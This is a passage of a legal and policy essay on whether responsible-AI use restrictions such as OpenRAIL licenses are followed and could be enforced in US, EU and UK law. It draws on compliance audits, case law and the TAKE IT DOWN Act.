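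When projects used models with machine-learning licenses, they kept those licenses only 0.4% of the time. In 109,214 cases, a project with a permissive license used a model with a machine-learning license. These cases made up 84.9% of the violations that Jewitt and colleagues counted between models and projects. Each case is one link between a model and a project, so a project that uses three such models counts three times.

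The 0.4% figure is not a rate of OpenRAIL breaches, or of license breaches in general. The category includes licenses that are not RAILs in the RAIL Initiative's sense. More importantly, code that calls a model may not trigger the pass-on duty. For example, a programmer might publish ten lines of code that load BLOOM by name. Anyone who runs them downloads the weights from Hugging Face, which displays the license. The programmer has distributed neither BLOOM nor a derivative and can reasonably license those ten lines under MIT. BigScience itself released BLOOM's source code under Apache 2.0.

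If the programmer then offers the program to customers as an online service, the duty applies, because the 2022 licenses count online access as distribution. But the bans would naturally go in the service's terms of use, which a scan of the code on GitHub would not cover. The scan can therefore flag people who complied, and it can also miss violators.

Jewitt and colleagues' result also depends heavily on legal interpretation. They added a rule that assumes an application must include the terms of any machine-learning license on a model it uses, whatever license covers the application's own code. With this rule, 35.5% of all links between models and projects were violations. When they applied two existing sets of compatibility rules to the same links, the rates were 1.1% and 3.2%, though those older rules were designed for ordinary software and may well miss real violations.

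A later audit by the same team, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat higher survival rate. It traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. License labels in the machine-learning category survived the step from model to application 4.2% of the time. The sample was different because it included only models that declare their training data, about 7% of models on Hugging Face. The audit also tracked license labels, not the full text of the licenses.

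Its most useful result for OpenRAIL concerns StarCoder, a code-writing model that BigCode released under an OpenRAIL license. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognizable license, 314 had dropped the OpenRAIL label. This result avoids the problem of the mixed category, but it doesn't settle whether an application that only calls the model has to keep the license's terms.

Advocates hoped that use restrictions would gain the standing of the GPL, a copyleft license. In the same audit, applications built on models with copyleft labels also had copyleft labels 39.0% of the time. Some of the difference from RAIL is probably coincidence, because programmers often choose the GPL for their own code whatever model they use, whereas few would think of choosing a RAIL. Even so, use restrictions plainly have not become part of how programmers license their applications.

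Programmers seem to neglect other license terms as well as ethical restrictions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people followed the far simpler terms of three permissive licenses, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD. They found that 95.8% of the models labeled with these licenses lacked the required license text. When a model did include the proper text and notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. If people overlook terms that are so easy to follow, the loss of RAIL labels probably reflects inattention more than disagreement with the bans.

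### Why misuse is hard to detect

A missing label is publicly visible, but a developer usually can't detect a forbidden use of a downloaded model because it sees neither the questions nor the answers. In the earlier clinic example, the company hosting the chatbot could have noticed the blood-test questions in its logs, but BigScience could not.

McDuff and colleagues compare monitoring compliance with these licenses to monitoring open source software, which relies on automatic scans, manual reviews and community reports. A scan can find licensed code in a program, but it is much less useful for finding out what someone does with the program. McDuff and colleagues suggest public forums where people could report violations, but acknowledge that universities and small organizations, which a ready-made license was supposed to help most, may struggle to follow up.

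Two technical methods could provide part of the evidence. In fingerprinting, a developer trains a model to give a distinctive reply to a secret phrase. If an online service gives the same reply, it is probably running that model or a derivative. Watermarking hides a detectable pattern in a model's outputs, so an investigator could link a harmful image to a particular model.

Fingerprints and watermarks identify the model but not the person who misused it. A fingerprint might show that a clinic's chatbot is based on BLOOM, but BigScience would still need to find out that the clinic was using it to interpret test results. A watermark on a harmful image links the model to the misuse, but it doesn't reveal who made the image. Anyone who has the weights can also easily switch off some watermarks by changing how the model generates its outputs. McDuff and colleagues say that workable methods are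 still lacking and that developers may instead train their models to perform badly at forbidden tasks. That would make the license less important, since the restriction would be built into the model.

Developers can also require people to accept the terms, and sometimes to identify themselves, before downloading. Longpre and colleagues found that models with such requirements, including many of Meta's Llama models, accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. These requirements give the developer a record of who agreed to the license, which would help in a dispute. The record doesn't show what those people did next, and it doesn't cover anyone who gets a copy from someone else.

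### Takedown notices and a public lawsuit

In the best-known action by a model's owner, Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice over a tool for downloading the weights of its first LLaMA model, which had leaked in 2023. Meta had offered the model only to approved researchers. The notice shows that an owner with a legal department can act quickly against public distribution when there is a website to complain to. It does not show that an owner can stop a forbidden use, which may happen on a private computer. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues, who include some of the creators of these licenses, still described use restrictions as untested in court. The number of court cases is an incomplete measure of enforcement, however, because complaints settled privately would leave little public trace.

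Public authorities have taken legal action against one of the harms the licenses were meant to prevent. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. A site that used Stable Diffusion for this would very likely breach the license's ban on harassing people, and its ban on exploiting minors if the photographs showed children. But the city was not a licensor, and it sued under California's unfair competition law. It did not have to prove which model a site used or that its operator had accepted a license. Several of the sites later went offline, and one operator settled.

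## Whether a court would enforce the use restrictions

A licensor who discovers a forbidden use could sue for copyright infringement or for breach of contract. Copyright, unlike a contract, binds people who never agreed to it. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examine both routes under US law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They expect most attempts to run into serious trouble, chiefly because the weights may have no owner. Chae, Kim and colleagues, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), also think copyright in weights is unlikely, but note that there is no settled precedent.

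### Copyright

US courts divide the terms of a copyright license into conditions and covenants. A condition limits the permission itself, so anyone who breaks it is copying without permission. A covenant is a promise, so breaking it may breach a contract but does not infringe copyright.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen had released model-railway software under an open source license that let people copy and change it if they kept the credits and marked their changes. Matthew Katzer's company did not comply. The appeals court held that these terms were conditions, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, and Blizzard's terms forbade such bots. The court treated the ban as a covenant rather than a condition because using a bot did not involve any of the rights that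 copyright reserves to an owner, such as copying or distribution. It reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement.

A ban on harassing people looks more like the ban on bots in *MDY*. The 2022 licenses help the licensor a little by making the copyright permission "subject to" their terms, but *MDY* suggests that this wording is not enough. The duty to pass on the license terms is closer to the terms in *Jacobsen* because it governs distribution. Someone who re-uploads Stable Diffusion without its license is therefore more likely to be infringing copyright than someone who uses it to harass a colleague.

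All this assumes that copyright protects the weights. US copyright requires a human author, and in 2023 the Copyright Office applied that rule to AI outputs. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user asks for a picture but the machine determines how the request is carried out. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where engineers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers. They add that weights are functional because they amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation.

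The best counterargument is an analogy with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a court held that copying object code infringes copyright even though people cannot read it. Someone who downloads a weights file copies it just as literally, and ordinary programs are functional too, so the fact that weights are functional can't settle the matter alone. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their reply is good, but it makes their case depend almost entirely on human authorship.

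A licensor could instead claim the training data as a compilation. Copyright can protect an original selection even if other people own each item. But in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court denied protection to an ordinary telephone directory because it lacked creativity, and Henderson and Lemley see little more creativity in collecting whatever is on the web. BigScience has a better argument than most, since its participants chose many of BLOOM's sources by hand. But it would also have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the collection, and a list of numbers rarely resembles a collection of texts that closely. Companies sued by artists and writers have another reason to avoid this argument, because they tell courts that their models do not store other people's works.

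Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but this gives the licensor little control, because users can load the same weights with other software. BLOOM's licensor can't use copyright in the source code to enforce the use restrictions, because they don't apply to that code.

Doubts about copyright also weaken takedown notices, because the US notice procedure exists for copyright owners. The advocates recommend these notices as a cheaper remedy than a lawsuit. Meta sent them over its leaked LLaMA weights but, according to Henderson and Lemley, gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. A website can still remove a model under its own rules.

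### Agreement to the terms

A licensor can sue for breach of contract without holding a copyright, but only if the user agreed to the license. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. They generally don't enforce terms that are only linked from a website, unless the user knew of them or had fair notice. The official download pages for Llama and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion models now require a click. Someone who downloads a copy that was re-uploaded without the license has not clicked to accept anything, so they have a strong defense. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public posts without logging in.

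OpenRAILs do have one advantage over separately published use policies: their bans are part of the license, so a user cannot point to one document that allows what another forbids. Alibaba, by contrast, releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but has a separate usage policy that the model pages do not mention. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad permission leaves no room for such a policy.

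### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a valid contract can be unenforceable if federal copyright law preempts the claim. Contract claims arise under state law, and copyright law displaces state-law claims that conflict with it or are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts usually ask whether the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and they disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as one.

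*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for licensors. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings under a license that forbade commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg resold the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, enforced the license, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only the parties to it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a song lyrics website whose terms forbade visitors to copy the lyrics, though Genius did not own them. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions, but the court held that federal law displaced the claim, because a promise not to copy gave Genius the same right that copyright gives an owner.

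Model weights may lack copyright, but copyright law could still preempt a licensor's contract claim. Most courts apply preemption to unprotected material as well, since private contracts could otherwise restrict what Congress left free to use. The Eleventh Circuit, however, held in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004) that a claim over ideas is not preempted, because ideas fall outside copyright altogether. Henderson and Lemley hope courts will ignore that decision. If a court followed it and regarded weights as a pure method, the contract claim would survive preemption for the same reason the copyright claim failed.

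In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge, William Alsup, asked more broadly whether enforcing a contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. The social network X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Alsup ruled against X because its terms would have created a private copyright system over material that X did not own, and would have bound hundreds of millions of users who had never negotiated them. He distinguished X's terms from a contract between two sophisticated parties, and from privacy law, which serves a purpose outside copyright.

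A court is more likely to enforce a ban on harmful use than a ban on copying or competing. A developer that forbids people to train a rival model on its model's outputs is trying to control copying and derivative works, much as Genius did, while a ban on impersonating people protects their privacy and reputation, whoever owns the model. Henderson and Lemley compare this to *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which surfers sued a clothing company over an old photograph of them. Their claim survived because the company had gone beyond republishing the picture and used their names and likenesses to sell shirts.

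This reasoning favors enforcing narrow bans on conduct far removed from copying. It less clearly supports enforcing a standard list that binds anyone in the world who downloads a file, because Alsup was troubled by mass terms of that kind. The 2022 licenses do not specify a court or a state's law, so the result could also depend on where the licensor sues.

The pass-on duty limits how people distribute a model and its derivatives, so it resembles copyright more closely than the bans do, and a contract claim based on it is more likely to be preempted. The bans are therefore easier to enforce under contract law, and the pass-on duty under copyright law. This split is a problem for the license because its bans reach later users only if each distributor passes them on.

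### Three people and one set of images

Suppose Adam, Ben and Carl each help spread sexual images of a real woman without her consent. Adam downloads Stable Diffusion from a page where he has to accept the license, then makes images of her and posts them. Ben does the same with a re-uploaded copy that came without terms. Carl has never used the model, but he reposts the images.

The licensor has its best case against Adam, who accepted a ban on harassing people and broke it. He could argue that copyright law preempts the contract claim, but the purpose of this ban has little to do with copying. An infringement claim would be much harder, because the licensor would have to establish copyright in the weights and then distinguish *MDY*. The contract claim would be weaker if Adam had kept the images to himself, because the license does not mention sexual images and it is debatable whether making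 them harasses a person who never learns of them.

The licensor's case against Ben depends mainly on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, he needed permission to copy them, and only the license gives that permission. He would have to accept the license, including its bans, or admit that he copied without permission, and the licensor could sue him either way. If copyright does not protect the weights, he needed no permission, and the licensor has no claim against him unless it can show that he knew of the terms and agreed to them. It could still sue whoever re-uploaded the model for leaving out the license, if it can identify that person and overcome the preemption argument.

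The licensor has no realistic claim against Carl. He did not agree to any terms or copy any weights, and the license gives the licensor no general ownership of the images.

The woman has better options that do not depend on the license. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not let her sue, but some state laws do. California's covers people who share sexual deepfakes that someone else made, so it could apply to Carl as well as Adam and Ben. She would not have to prove which model made the images or whether anyone had clicked to accept the license.

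Other laws give the licensor little extra help. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes unauthorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate it merely by misusing something they had permission to access. A user who switches off a model's filter for sexual content is changing a file that the developer freely gave them. The Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's safeguards does not violate the ban on breaking digital locks.

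### Who could sue, and for what

Stable Diffusion's license at least names two of the model's developers, whereas BLOOM's licensor is the BigScience participants as a group. US federal courts let an unincorporated group sue in its own name over a federal right such as copyright, but its ability to sue over a contract depends on state law. A defendant could also argue that the group no longer exists because the BigScience workshop has ended. Individual participants or Hugging Face might sue instead, but they would have to show they own rights in the model or are parties to the license. BigScience's ability to sue is therefore doubtful, though a court would not necessarily dismiss the case.

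A victim could argue that the license was meant to protect people like her, which would make her an intended third-party beneficiary under contract law. In January 2023, Mitchell compared this argument to a pending case against the television maker Vizio. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, had bought Vizio televisions and claimed that the GPL entitled buyers to the source code, although it had not written the software. When asked whether someone harassed with an OpenRAIL model could sue in the same way, Mitchell said, "I don't know." The argument would matter most for conduct that is harmful but legal, where the victim has no other claim.

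A licensor that wins in court might gain little. Contract damages normally compensate the licensor for its own loss, and a licensor that gives its model away has lost no fee. Mitchell points out that a successful suit may produce only a court order to obey the license, with punishment for contempt if the defendant ignores it. Such an order could help against a known company that sells a forbidden service, but not against someone the licensor can't find. In US contract cases each side usually pays its own lawyers, so the licensor could lose money even if it wins.

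Copyright offers more, because a court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. It can also award legal fees. But to qualify for these awards, the owner generally must have registered the work before the infringement began, so a licensor would first have to persuade the Copyright Office that the weights have a human author.

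The sample license by Contractor and colleagues listed what the licensor could do about a forbidden use: end the license, demand the destruction of all copies, notify the people affected and post a notice of the violation on its own website for a year. The 2022 licenses have no such list. Some of those remedies might have been hard to enforce, but with an agreed list the licensor would not have had to prove a financial loss before getting anything useful.

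### The case for enforceability

The strongest defense comes from lawyers who think critics exaggerate the legal obstacles. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replies to Kate Downing's claim that vagueness would make some of the bans unenforceable. Courts strike down vague criminal laws because people must obey them whether or not they agreed to them. When a contract term is unclear, however, a court normally works out its meaning from the wording and context, with a dictionary if necessary. It rarely finds an agreement so unclear that no contract exists. Mitchell adds that such a finding would leave the user with no license at all, which would not help a company that had relied on one. That last point holds only if the weights are protected by copyright, because otherwise the user would not need a license.

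Mitchell also looks at how companies respond to use restrictions. Douglas Crockford released software under a very vague restriction, that people use it "for Good, not Evil", and by his account IBM repeatedly asked for waivers. Companies worth suing tend to follow such terms or avoid the software. This is evidence that the terms deter companies, but not of what a court would decide. Henderson and Lemley observe that a company may prefer to avoid long litigation even when it expects to win. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that the law would not enforce.

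A licensor looking for a test case would want to sue a company that clicked to accept the license, then openly sold a service that plainly breached a precise ban. The licensor would file in a circuit that follows *ProCD* and seek an injunction. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms could be enforceable on facts like these. A large developer that trained its model on other people's websites, possibly against their terms, would be an unsympathetic plaintiff, and a defeat could strengthen the preemption rules for everyone. A university group that wants no money would be more sympathetic, but it is less likely to be able to afford the case.

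### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law leaves more room for enforcing use restrictions by contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a website had taken flight data from Ryanair's site even though the site's terms forbade it. The EU's highest court held that if a database has no protection under the EU's Database Directive, the directive does not stop its owner from restricting use by contract. That is almost the reverse of *X Corp.*, although national contract and consumer law still apply. The licensor must still prove agreement, so Ben could still raise his defense.

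Ownership of the weights is doubtful in Europe too. EU copyright requires an author's own intellectual creation. The separate EU database right does not require creativity. It protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, but only for collections of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing alone. The EU's highest court has also held that investment in creating data does not count, and training creates the weights. The training dataset is a more plausible candidate for the right than the model.

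The UK has a similar database right and an unusual copyright rule that might help a licensor. Under its 1988 copyright act, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. That rule would answer the objection that no human wrote the weights, but the licensor would still have to show that the weights are an original work of a kind the act protects. The government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

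### Statutes or licenses

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not developers, should decide which uses of AI are good or bad. Laws go through a political process, while a company writes its terms alone and can enforce whichever ones serve its interests. They expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before bans on harassment. They also worry that strict terms deter careful researchers who test models for faults, while people who intend harm ignore the terms. Some bans, such as a blanket ban on medical uses, could do damage if they became common.

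Advocates reply that licenses can fill the gap until a law is passed. A license can take effect the day a model is released, while legal action can take years. Contractor and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which US regulators sued in December 2020 over conduct that included its 2012 purchase of Instagram. Some gaps in US law may be permanent. The First Amendment prevents lawmakers from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private contract can forbid them, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge.

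The reply's point about timing is fair, but it relies on the license working in the meantime. Without a statute, enforcing a license depends on a licensor with the money and motive to sue and a defendant who agreed to the terms.

California's AI Transparency Act combines the two approaches. It requires developers of large generative AI systems to put hidden markers in generated content and to make licensees promise to keep that function working. A developer that learns a licensee has removed the function must revoke the license within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the licenses are unenforceable. But the act also orders a licensee to stop using the system after revocation, and because that duty comes from the statute, it does not depend on anyone owning the weights.
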